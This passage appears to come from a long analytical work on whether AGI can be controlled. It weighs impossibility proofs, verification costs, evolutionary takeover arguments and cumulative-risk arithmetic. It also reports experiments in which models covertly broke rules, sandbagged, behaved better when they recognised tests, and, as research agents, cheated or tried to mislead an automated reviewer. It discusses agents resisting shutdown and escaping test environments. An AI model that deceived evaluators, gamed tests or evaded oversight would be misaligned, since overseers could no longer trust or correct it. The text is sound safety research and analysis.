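It can be harder to tell whether a solution resolves the conflict when it changes what the condition applies to. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by having a program produce two outputs, a calibrated risk score and a yes-or-no label with equal error rates. A judge who uses the score gets a calibrated estimate of risk. But if the judge sees only the label, Chouldechova's equation still applies to it, so "high-risk" will mean a different chance of reoffending in each group, which calibration was supposed to prevent.

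Measuring an agent's usefulness separately for each run length raises the same question. This measures what users want from an assistant whose working hours people decide, but it leaves out most of the job of an agent that is supposed to keep a power station running.

The requirement that an agent obey a shutdown button is much harder to relax than a fairness requirement, because an agent that escapes control once may never be under control again, whereas small unfairnesses stay small. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of trying to delay shutdown at each opportunity has a 97 per cent chance of trying at least once in ten independent opportunities. As with the guards that check programs, a low average failure rate offers little protection if the agent can choose when to resist.

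## Results on the cost of verifying and achieving control

Some results leave control possible but put a price on it. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive checker, for instance, always gives the right answer, but for a network with inputs of L bits it has 2ᴸ cases to get through. Suppose that a computer can check a billion cases a second:

| Input length L | Cases to check | Time for one computer |
|---|---|---|
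| 20 bits | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹ | more than 10²⁸⁴ years |

A million computers could finish the 80-bit check in 38 years, so a rich government might manage it. Nobody could finish the 1,000-bit check, even with a computer for every atom in the observable universe. The question is still decidable in all three rows, by the same method.

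The table shows how much work one method takes, but another method may take less. A *lower bound* is a proven minimum on the work required by any method of a given kind. If a checker must be certain and can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs, the lower bound is 2ᴸ tests, because any input it skips could set off a disaster. A checker that can read the program may need far fewer tests. For example, if it finds that the program ignores all but the first 20 of its 1,000 input bits, about a million tests are enough.

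### Worst-case hardness

Computer scientists usually measure a problem's difficulty by its worst case, the hardest example of each size. One standard hard problem is to tell whether a logical formula is a tautology, such as "It is raining or it isn't", which is true whatever its variables stand for. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ combinations of true and false, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

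Recognising tautologies is also *coNP-complete*. The family coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" can be confirmed by a counterexample that is quick to check. A fast method for recognising tautologies would give one for every problem in coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved it. The intractability of coNP-complete problems is therefore a conjecture, unlike Turing's theorem.

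In practice, programs called SAT solvers can handle very large formulas. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say in *Provably safe systems* that engineers routinely used them to check chip designs by 2000. Real designs are easier to check than the worst case because people designed them to work. Good programmers have a reason to think each part of their code is right, and a checker can divide the code into the same parts. Suppose a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each. A search for the whole proof may have to try 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. If the proof splits into two independent halves, the search takes 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ tries, about two million.

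An AGI may not be one of the easy cases. Nobody designed the inner workings of a large neural network part by part, so there is no reason to think that each part is right. People would have to study such networks to find out how close they come to the worst case.

### Five arguments for logical impossibility

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, uses worst-case hardness and four other arguments to claim that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". It begins with a paradox: people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but teaching a machine those rules would take a complete set of examples, which nobody could compile without the list. A learner can do well without a complete set, though. Children learn to recognise dogs from a few examples and are right about most of the dogs they meet later. Learning from incomplete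 examples leaves some errors, so the paradox is an argument only against achieving perfect safety.

Yao then presents five "pillars", each supposed to be sufficient by itself.

| Pillar | What it assumes | What it concludes | If people tolerate some error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | A tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe | Safe networks take up zero volume among all possible networks | Fails |
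| Computational | The system can imitate any logical formula with m variables | Checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete | Holds only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ |
| Statistical | An AI learns about disasters only from real ones | Learning about a one-in-a-million disaster takes over a million samples | The AI can skip some of the rarest disasters |
| Information | Safety consists of a vast number of unrelated rules | No feasible network can store them all | The network can leave out rules that seldom matter |
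| Dynamic | Capability comes from broad patterns, safety from sharp exceptions | Training for capability generally damages safety | Unaffected, but the argument is informal |

Yao's proof of the geometric pillar is faulty. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change can make a network unsafe even if it is safe with room to spare, but also says that the safety margin varies continuously, which means that a small enough change can reduce it only slightly. Yao's simulation also found safe systems. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01, so finding one by picking at random would take about 270 tries on average.

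According to a related theorem, training will never reach the safe region. Its axioms are that the region is extremely thin and that training paths miss thin regions, which together amount to most of the conclusion. Training also isn't a random walk, so it could reach a thin region, just as a marble dropped into a bowl settles at the lowest point even though that point takes up none of the bowl's area.

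The computational argument is sound, but only for very small error tolerances. Its proof turns a formula with m variables into a system that misbehaves on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. If the formula isn't a tautology, the system fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs. A checker that could distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 2⁻ᵐ could therefore determine whether the formula is a tautology. For 80 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is about one in 10²⁴, and the proof doesn't apply to any larger tolerance.

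With a larger tolerance, the checker can take a random sample. If a system fails on more than a share ε of its inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. About 4.6 billion tests without a failure would therefore give 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, whether the inputs have 80 bits or 1,000. A tolerance of one in a billion falls in the region Yao calls intractable only for simple systems, because it is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. The computer in the first table could check every case of such a system in about half a second. Yao, however, writes that this tolerance falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system.

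Sampling measures the failure rate only on inputs like the ones tested, and even a low rate per decision may be too high. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error per billion decisions, would fail every 11.6 days on average. Yao also argues that a capable, misaligned AI would look for the inputs on which safety fails, so only the worst case matters. That is a good reason for wanting a guarantee that covers every input. But the theorem is about the hardest *system* to check, and people could refuse to run that system without a proof, as the cautious guard does.

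Yao tries to extend the pillars to non-zero errors with a further theorem that the policies within any tolerated error take up zero volume. That can't be right, because every policy has an error of at most 100 per cent. The proof treats policies with an error of at most 2 per cent, say, as a subset of those with an error of at most 1 per cent, when the reverse is true. Yao reports that work on checking the core theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, was still in progress, and such a check should catch this mistake.

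So the claim of logical impossibility fails once a non-zero error is allowed. The paper comes close to conceding this when it calls its results "not a declaration of impossibility". It ends by presenting developers with a choice between limiting capability, accepting some unverified risk and finding new approaches to safety.

### The cost of agreeing on values

A checker needs to know what to check for. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how much people and AIs would need to communicate to agree on this. A revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), appeared at a major AI conference.

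In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, face M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world, and a function scores every state between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They agree when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, so real agents should find agreement harder.

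Even so, in the hardest cases every possible way of exchanging messages takes at least this many bits, up to a constant factor:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Suppose ten agents must agree on five tasks to within 0.01. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the formula gives about 3,300 bits. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles it, so greater precision adds far fewer bits than a proportional increase in tasks or agents.

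Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. This follows only if M, the number of values, is enormous. Agreeing on a million separate values would take the same ten agents about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes. A phone can download that in seconds, though people could hardly answer that many questions. The number of bits becomes unmanageable if the number of values grows with the number of possible states of the world, which is Nayebi's example of a bad case.

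For narrower kinds of method, Nayebi proves higher bounds. Let ν measure how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start, on a scale where the bounds take it to be at most 1. If the agents' beliefs must end up closer than they began by a certain margin, the cost is at least M × N² × (ν + log(1/ε)), which adds little. If each message can shift beliefs only gradually, and the agents first work out a common starting point in a particular way, the bound becomes

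M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

This can be vastly larger, because a world described by 1,000 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

Agents with limited computing power may have to learn by sampling, and Nayebi constructs a case in which the number of samples grows as eᴰ, where D is the number of states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers meant, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. But in that case the agents' beliefs may initially differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, which for a hundred states is less than one part in 10⁴³. As in Yao's theorem, the hard part is ruling out something extremely improbable. This is worth doing if the harm would be vast or if an AI might seek out that improbable state.

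Nayebi also gives an example in which the upper limit on the steps two agents might need to agree, using one method, is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. A better method could be much quicker.

The paper recommends agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating tests on situations where failure would be dangerous, rather than trying to cover every state. Nayebi's plain-language summary, *from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, proposes corrigibility as the short list. The AI would have five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving its off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. No gain on the task could then make up for disabling the switch. A short list is easier to agree on, but it is also easy to leave things off it. One reader noticed that "don't kill all the humans" wasn't on the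 list, and Nayebi replied that the fourth goal could include it.

Another reader objected that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. An AI takes in about 10¹⁵ bits of text during pretraining, the first stage of its training, and if people could deduce most human values from that text, they would only need to point the AI to them. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies at whatever stage the bits are supplied. Both points are correct, since the theorem gives a minimum number of bits and doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain. For control alone, M might be as small as one, because the agents would only have to agree on when the machine must stop.

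### What it costs to prove that software is safe

The best-known example of how much work verification takes is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, compared with just over two for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take six.

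Verifying a program of ten million lines at seL4's original rate would take about 23,000 person-years. The effort per line might well rise with size, because the parts of a large proof depend on each other and *PROMISE* (2026) notes that organising them takes considerable engineering effort.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid verifying large neural networks. AI would instead discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary software, with a proof that the software meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only software that came with such a proof. A short program could check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. A complete checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, takes only 300 lines of Python.

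Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument holds for a machine with a complete description. But it also means that every such machine that is safe has a proof of safety, even if that proof is just a list of all the cases and nobody has found it. People without the proof can't be certain the machine is safe, but they may still have good evidence, so they need the proof only if they insist on certainty. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may have to be an AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code. They hope that tools for examining networks from outside can extract that knowledge sooner.

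In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a less demanding standard. Their systems need a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The result can be either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, so that society can decide how much risk to allow. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent a decade without anyone having to prove that a bridge would never fall.

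Both proposals need a description of the physical world, and critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough one. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even if they did, a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to require a proof of safety before they run. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does.

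This argument is convincing when applied to a machine that is supposed to make every harmless molecule and no harmful ones, but weaker for a cautious machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should err towards overestimating possible effects, and a synthesiser could refuse everything except sequences that biologists have long used safely. Such a synthesiser would require little new biological knowledge, but it would not help discover new drugs.

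Rules about computers are much easier to write. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a proof that a system follows such a rule holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are true. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers announced that many processors leaked secrets through traces of work they had started and then abandoned, a kind of failure that a proof about C code doesn't cover.

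### Proofs written by AI

Language models have begun to take over some of the proving. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested them on proofs about systems software written in Rust and reported high success rates for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Proof writing suits unreliable models because the checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, 2026) describes AutoReal, a prover developed with seL4 in mind. It had a success rate of 53.88 per cent in one of its tests, and stronger models have come out since.

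A success rate of about a half doesn't halve the work. Suppose that the theorems a model can prove are the easier half and would have taken people a fifth of their time. A project of 20 person-years would then take 16, plus the time and money spent running the model, which *VeruSAGE-Bench* warns are not a small problem. It also found that the models had limited ability to handle abstraction in large systems and to find invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a program's run and that many proofs depend on.

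Even if proofs take less effort, people also have to write the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) identifies specifications and proofs as the two tasks that demand immense human effort, and its own system, tested on the seL4 kernel, automates only the proofs. A checker can detect a mistake in a proof, but not a specification that describes the wrong behavior. Kernel designers know fairly well what they want a kernel to do, but nobody has a comparable specification for an AGI, and a faster prover won't produce one.

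The 20 person-years that seL4 took depended on the tools of its time. In 2009 that figure was a good reason to think that verifying very large programs was infeasible, but anyone who uses the argument now has to check how much work verification would take with today's tools. Better tools don't change theorems, such as the one that a checker with access only to outputs will always need 2ᴸ tests to be certain about L bits. A computer a million times faster would only extend exhaustive checking from 80 bits to 100 in the same time. People can avoid that bound only by changing its assumptions, for example by letting the checker read the program or by accepting one failure in a billion.

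## Arguments that control must fail in the long run

Accepting one failure in a billion makes testing practical, but small risks add up over centuries, and a system that passes its tests today may change later. Some writers conclude that people would eventually lose control of any AGI, however well it behaved at first. They rarely derive this formally, and their arguments appeal either to natural selection among machines or to the accumulation of risk.

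### Substrate-needs convergence

The boldest of these arguments comes from Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the physical material a system is made of. The 2023 online debate over "practical" and "logical" unsolvability was about this argument. According to the summary *Substrate Needs Convergence*, evolutionary pressure will change AGI so that it keeps expanding until biological life can't survive on Earth, and a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life is "impossible in principle". Will Petillo's essay *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives the argument in nine steps, which rest largely on four premises.

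Ellen defines general AI as learning machinery that runs, repairs and replaces its own parts without human help. This definition is narrower than the usual one. It excludes a program that outperforms people at every intellectual task if people still have to run the power stations and chip factories. The definition leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone will build such machinery. Ellen expects companies to build it by replacing workers with cheaper machines.

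The machinery has different physical needs from people. Chip makers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, and computation runs best in extreme cold, while people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. These are facts of physics and chemistry, but the difference is also partly a matter of definition. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen says that an AI that moved to a completely organic substrate would no longer be artificial. Different needs don't have to conflict, though, since a chip factory keeps its furnaces hot while people work comfortably in the next room. Ellen replies that temperature is misleadingly easy to contain, and that machinery would need innumerable other conditions that it couldn't keep local. Whether those conditions would spread across the planet is an empirical question too.

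Selection acts on every effect of the machinery's parts. The parts vary as the machinery learns new code, replaces hardware and connects old components in new ways. If a change happens to help a part last longer or get copied more often, there will be more such parts later. This follows almost as a matter of logic from variation, copying and unequal success, and it requires no intent. For example, rats that carry the parasite *Toxoplasma* lose their fear of the smell of cats, and the cats that eat them pass the parasite on. How much harmful variation an AGI would produce is an empirical question. One critic pointed out that error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes as rare as anyone likes, and that without variation there is nothing to select. Ellen answered that such codes protect stored bits, whereas a learning system has to keep changing.

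Finally, an AGI can correct only a fraction of the effects it causes. To correct itself, it must sense what its parts are doing, model its surroundings, simulate what will happen, compare the result with its goals and then act. It loses information or time at every step. Ellen adds that monitoring the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own. It is safe to say that no machine can physically track everything it causes.

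Ellen draws two conclusions. The weaker one, about verification, is that nobody could ever guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below some reasonable limit. The stronger one is that the chance approaches certainty in the long run, whatever the design. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years, partly because machines can copy code and build new hardware much faster than people reproduce.

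### Does selection have to win?

Even if all four premises are true, an AGI might still have enough control to counteract selection. Petillo therefore adds the claim that the control an AGI would need to preserve its goals is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system". He says that proving this is beyond the scope of his essay, which claims only that the theory is plausible. Ellen agrees that the argument depends mainly on this claim.

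He believes it because selection has more channels to work through than control has, but the outcome also depends on how fast each works. Mitchell Porter, Ellen's main critic in 2023, said that control could succeed in simple toy worlds, and one is easy to construct. Suppose that unwanted variants multiply by 1.1 in every cycle of learning and repair, and inspectors then remove a random 20 per cent of them. Four in five variants escape each inspection, yet the population shrinks by 12 per cent a cycle, because 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. In general, variants that multiply by g die out if inspectors remove more than 1 − 1/g of them each time, which here is about 9 per cent. If a fixed number of new variants also arises in every cycle, the population settles at a steady level instead of dying out.

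Ellen replies, reasonably, that correction is itself a form of selection. Inspectors remove the variants they can detect and leave the rest to multiply, so a variant they never notice would go on growing by 10 per cent a cycle. But a variant that is making the planet uninhabitable must have large effects at some point, and large effects are easier to notice. The theory holds only if, under every possible design, the harm stays hidden until nobody can reverse it. That may happen under some designs, but no one has shown that it must happen under all of them.

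Petillo offers an intuition for the missing step. In a gas, prediction errors cancel out, so an engineer can work out the pressure without following each molecule. When three bodies orbit each other, tiny errors grow until the prediction is useless. If the world is more like three orbiting bodies, an AGI could never simulate it well enough to control its own effects. But people control many things they can't predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth makes its path unstable, and engineers keep it there with a short thruster burn every few weeks.

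Ellen also holds that control gets harder with size, because a system can control a smaller share of its own effects as it gains components. The usual analogy is cancer, which starts when a few cells multiply at the expense of the body. But elephants have far more cells than mice and don't get correspondingly more cancer. Biologists think one reason is that elephants carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing. Larger animals evolved better defences, and designers might deliberately build better defences into larger AI systems.

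Porter gave toilet-trained children and Hindus who don't eat cattle as examples of lasting restraint. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and evolved to listen to them, which wouldn't be true of an AGI, and that a child's lapses do only local damage. Among machines, he said, restraint would have to be virtually universal, because a few that kept expanding would be enough to kill everyone. But a few would be enough only if the other machines did nothing to stop them. Most people don't steal, and they pay the police to deal with those who do. A society of restrained AIs could likewise stop the exceptions if it stayed stronger than them.

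A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggested that if people can work out that an aligned superintelligence would drift, it could too, and would shut itself down before that happened. A defender of the theory answered that it might instead conclude that alignment was impossible and turn to other goals. But learning that it couldn't protect people forever would give it little reason to stop caring about them, just as parents look after their children despite knowing that they themselves will die.

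### The demand for a formal model

One reader asked for a short, fully specified argument with a simple set-up, ideally a formal one. Ellen answered that a simple model would leave too much out, a full one would overwhelm people, and a formal one would require them to learn a new language, as Gödel's theorems had. The reader later dropped the demand for full formality but still thought that even an incomplete toy model would help a lot. Another reader, commenting on Petillo's essay, asked for a link to the proof of the crucial step. Ellen asked whether people would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar notation, and said he was looking for careful thinkers who would first take the time to understand the argument's shape.

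His difficulty is real, since most readers give an outsider's argument only a few minutes. But Gödel's readers had a proof, and mathematicians checked it. As Petillo says, the theory is a plausible account of how control might fail. Without a derivation of the missing step that others have checked, it is not evidence that control is impossible.

### Natural selection as a tendency

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from a similar idea but makes a weaker claim. He argues that when systems vary and compete, those that pursue their own interests typically gain an advantage over those that are altruistic to another species. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will likely have undesirable traits, which could lead to humanity losing control of its future. He also thinks people could stop this process by coordinating.

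"Selfish" here describes the effects of an AI's behaviour, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. This behaviour counts as selfish because it reduces human control. The overview says that control over an ecosystem of competing AIs "may be difficult" to maintain in the long run. How people compete could make this forecast come true or prevent it.

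Even the traits that selection will favor in AI are disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, so it will become submissive and flattering rather than domineering. On this view, the greater danger is that AI will reinforce the beliefs of unbalanced people. This seems right as long as people do the selecting and can tell what they are getting. But the argument hardly applies to machines that no longer need customers, and a system selected for pleasing people may learn to look safe without being safe.

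Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, provide a formal model of selection among AIs, though not of Ellen and Landry's theory. Each AI either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies of itself. In each cycle of training and deployment there is a probability p that a shared failure hits all the AIs of one family. People then restore each helpful AI with probability s and each selfish one with probability 1 − s. Helping people therefore works as insurance, and selection can favour it even though it is costly in normal times. If people's only reward to AIs is restoration after a failure, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

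p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where a is the AIs' own ability to recover, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.

In one of their simulations, p is 0.1, c is 0.2 and s is 0.98, and people survive as AI becomes abundant only if at least 32 per cent of AI behaviour is helpful. If the AIs' ability to recover is a tenth of people's, the formula gives 39 per cent, which is enough. At three tenths it gives 20 per cent, so selection still favours some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive. At six tenths it gives zero.

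The model can produce the kind of inevitability that Ellen and Landry assert. If people have a limited capacity for repairs that they must spread over a growing number of AIs, AI can outgrow the human population unaided, and wholly selfish AI would do enough harm, then helpfulness disappears and the human population shrinks towards zero with probability 1. But if one repair serves every copy, as a software patch does, either side may win. From the same starting point, people won within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run that people won, AI had five shared failures in the first generation, which slowed its growth, compared with only one in a run that they lost. If AI can't recover at all without people, it can't drive them to extinction in the model, because it would collapse first.

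Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI harms people and that selection alone determines how AIs behave in the long run. The second assumption would be false if a designer or an AI deliberately kept the behaviour of later generations fixed. Lo and Zhao consider human control separately, and find that penalties for selfish behaviour encourage real compliance only within a certain range, because very strong penalties favour AIs that look compliant or evade inspection. They also find that alignment established by control can erode once the control ends. This is a reason to maintain control, but it doesn't show that control must end.

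### How risk accumulates

Control could also fail in the end without any selection, simply because people have to keep it up every year. This thought lies behind Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety. Let p₁ be the chance of losing control for good in the first year, p₂ the chance of losing it in the second year if it survives the first, and so on. The chance that control survives n years is then

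(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The long-run result depends on how the yearly risks change. These examples use invented figures:

| Yearly risk | Control survives 100 years | Control survives 1,000 years | Control survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% in the first decade, halving each decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |

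As long as no single year brings certain failure, control has some chance of lasting for ever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. When the risk keeps halving, as it did for the AI whose rewrites kept getting safer, the total is finite, and here it is 20 per cent. In the last row the risk also falls towards zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

So eventual failure is certain only if the yearly risks don't fall fast enough. Even then, it may not matter much. Failure is certain in the last row, but people's odds are better there than in the middle row for nearly 300 million years. Knowing that control must eventually fail is little help in deciding what to do without an estimate of when it will fail.

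In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic of substrate-needs convergence observed that people run many systems with very low failure rates by staying well within their limits and paying for backups. A defender replied that a Boeing airliner lost a door panel in flight in 2024, even though two fatal crashes of the same type of aircraft should have made the company more careful. He argued that failures happen where nobody thought to look, and that the number of unknown factors will never decrease with a superintelligence that keeps learning. But although accidents still surprise people, investigators learn from each crash, and the chance of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. The analogy fails on the most important point, because losing control of an AGI might leave nobody to investigate. For the risk from AGI to fall in the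 same way, people would have to learn from smaller failures that they survive.

Redundant safeguards are less reliable than they look. Porter suggested using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If five independent safeguards each fail in 1 per cent of years, the probability that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. Adding another such safeguard every decade would cut that risk a hundredfold each time. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what they are protecting. An AGI, he argued, would keep reconfiguring itself in ways the original safeguards couldn't contain. In effect, he doubts that the safeguards would fail independently. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a change that defeats all of them together, the yearly risk can't fall below that level, however many safeguards engineers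 add. They would have to replace the safeguards as the system changed.

Computers can copy a program exactly, so a safe AI need not become less safe with each generation. But identical copies have the same flaws, and Lo and Zhao base their model on the fact that AIs sharing weights and hardware can all fail at once. A correction can reach every copy just as quickly. Even if each system's yearly risk halves every decade, the total yearly risk stays roughly constant if the number of independent systems doubles in the same period, so control eventually fails.

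Competition tends to keep the risk from falling. A developer that spends another year on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and AIs that compete for hardware may get less of it if they accept limits on their growth. A single AI system, or a single alliance of AIs, would have no outside rivals. Ellen thinks that parts of a single system could still compete with each other, as cells do in cancer, though a system has more power over its own parts than over its rivals.

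Each time an AI modifies itself, something may go wrong, so more frequent changes can raise the yearly risk even if each change is safer than the last. The yearly risk falls if the risk per change shrinks faster than the number of changes grows, or if the AI stops modifying itself. An AI that is already good enough for its work could stop, unless it has to keep up with competitors.

The same arithmetic applies to Ellen's recommendation never to build AGI, because a ban also has to hold every year. If the chance that someone breaks it stays at 1 per cent a year, the ban has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century and is certain to fail eventually. Anyone who rejects control because it can't last for ever would have to reject the ban for the same reason. It is better to compare how fast the risk of each failing would decline and how much harm each failure would do.

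## Experiments and the record of deployed systems

People can learn how fast the risk of losing control falls, if it falls at all, only by observing real systems. Much more evidence is now available. Developers have published experiments in training misbehaviour out of their models, and in 2026 several of them had to explain what their agents had done without permission.

### What an observation can prove

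One controlled AGI would refute the claim that none can exist. But people would have observed it for only a limited number of years, and someone who shared Yampolskiy's standard could argue that this was too short a time to show that it was controlled.

No failure can show that control is impossible in the way that a success could show it is possible. When an agent gets out of an isolated test environment, this shows that the environment didn't contain that agent, but the next environment may be better built. It also matters whether anyone was really applying the method. If an engineer leaves a network connection open by mistake, the escape is good evidence about how carefully people try, but poor evidence about P(success | try), the probability of success if they do try. But if such mistakes happen in every organisation, however hard it tries, estimates of P(success | try) should include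 them.

Most of the evidence comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and success in controlling them is evidence of feasibility only if it carries over to stronger ones. Some methods work only because the system they restrain is weak. A stair gate works on a toddler who can't open the latch, but it stops working in a year or two, while teaching a child that stairs are dangerous works better as the child gets older. Isolation and monitoring are more like the gate. Training that relies on a model's understanding of what people want might be more like the teaching, although a model that understands people better can also deceive them better.

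Failures to control current systems are more likely to carry over to AGI than successes are. By Yampolskiy's reasoning about the hardest case, anyone who can't control weaker systems isn't ready to control a superintelligence. The exception is a failure caused by the system's limited ability, such as deleting the wrong file after misreading an instruction.

### Training misbehaviour out of models

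In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included lying about work, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. The researchers wrote principles that forbade covert action and trained the models to reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

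That is about a thirtyfold improvement from one round of training, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some of it came from the models learning to recognise tests. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that believing this made them behave better. Even if o3 never misbehaved when it recognised a test, recognition could explain its whole improvement only if the share of tests it mistook for real use had fallen to about a thirtieth of what it was. That would be a big change, but the written reasoning can't show whether it happened, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

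People invented the method in the experiments that trained small models to be neutral about shutdown. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents. The study covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results.

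The agents' score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of progress on them, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

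For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

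This is good evidence that people can make a known, measurable failure rarer and do it cheaply, since an agent cost about four dollars an hour to run. But the failures didn't disappear, and in two comparison runs on sycophancy the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

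The most relevant result on whether success carries over comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that model had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. A weaker system had therefore helped to align a stronger one, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a capability index, and the weaker one had an audit that could measure its progress.

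Both studies dealt with failures that somebody had already thought to look for. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. They also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, though these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

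### The incidents of 2026

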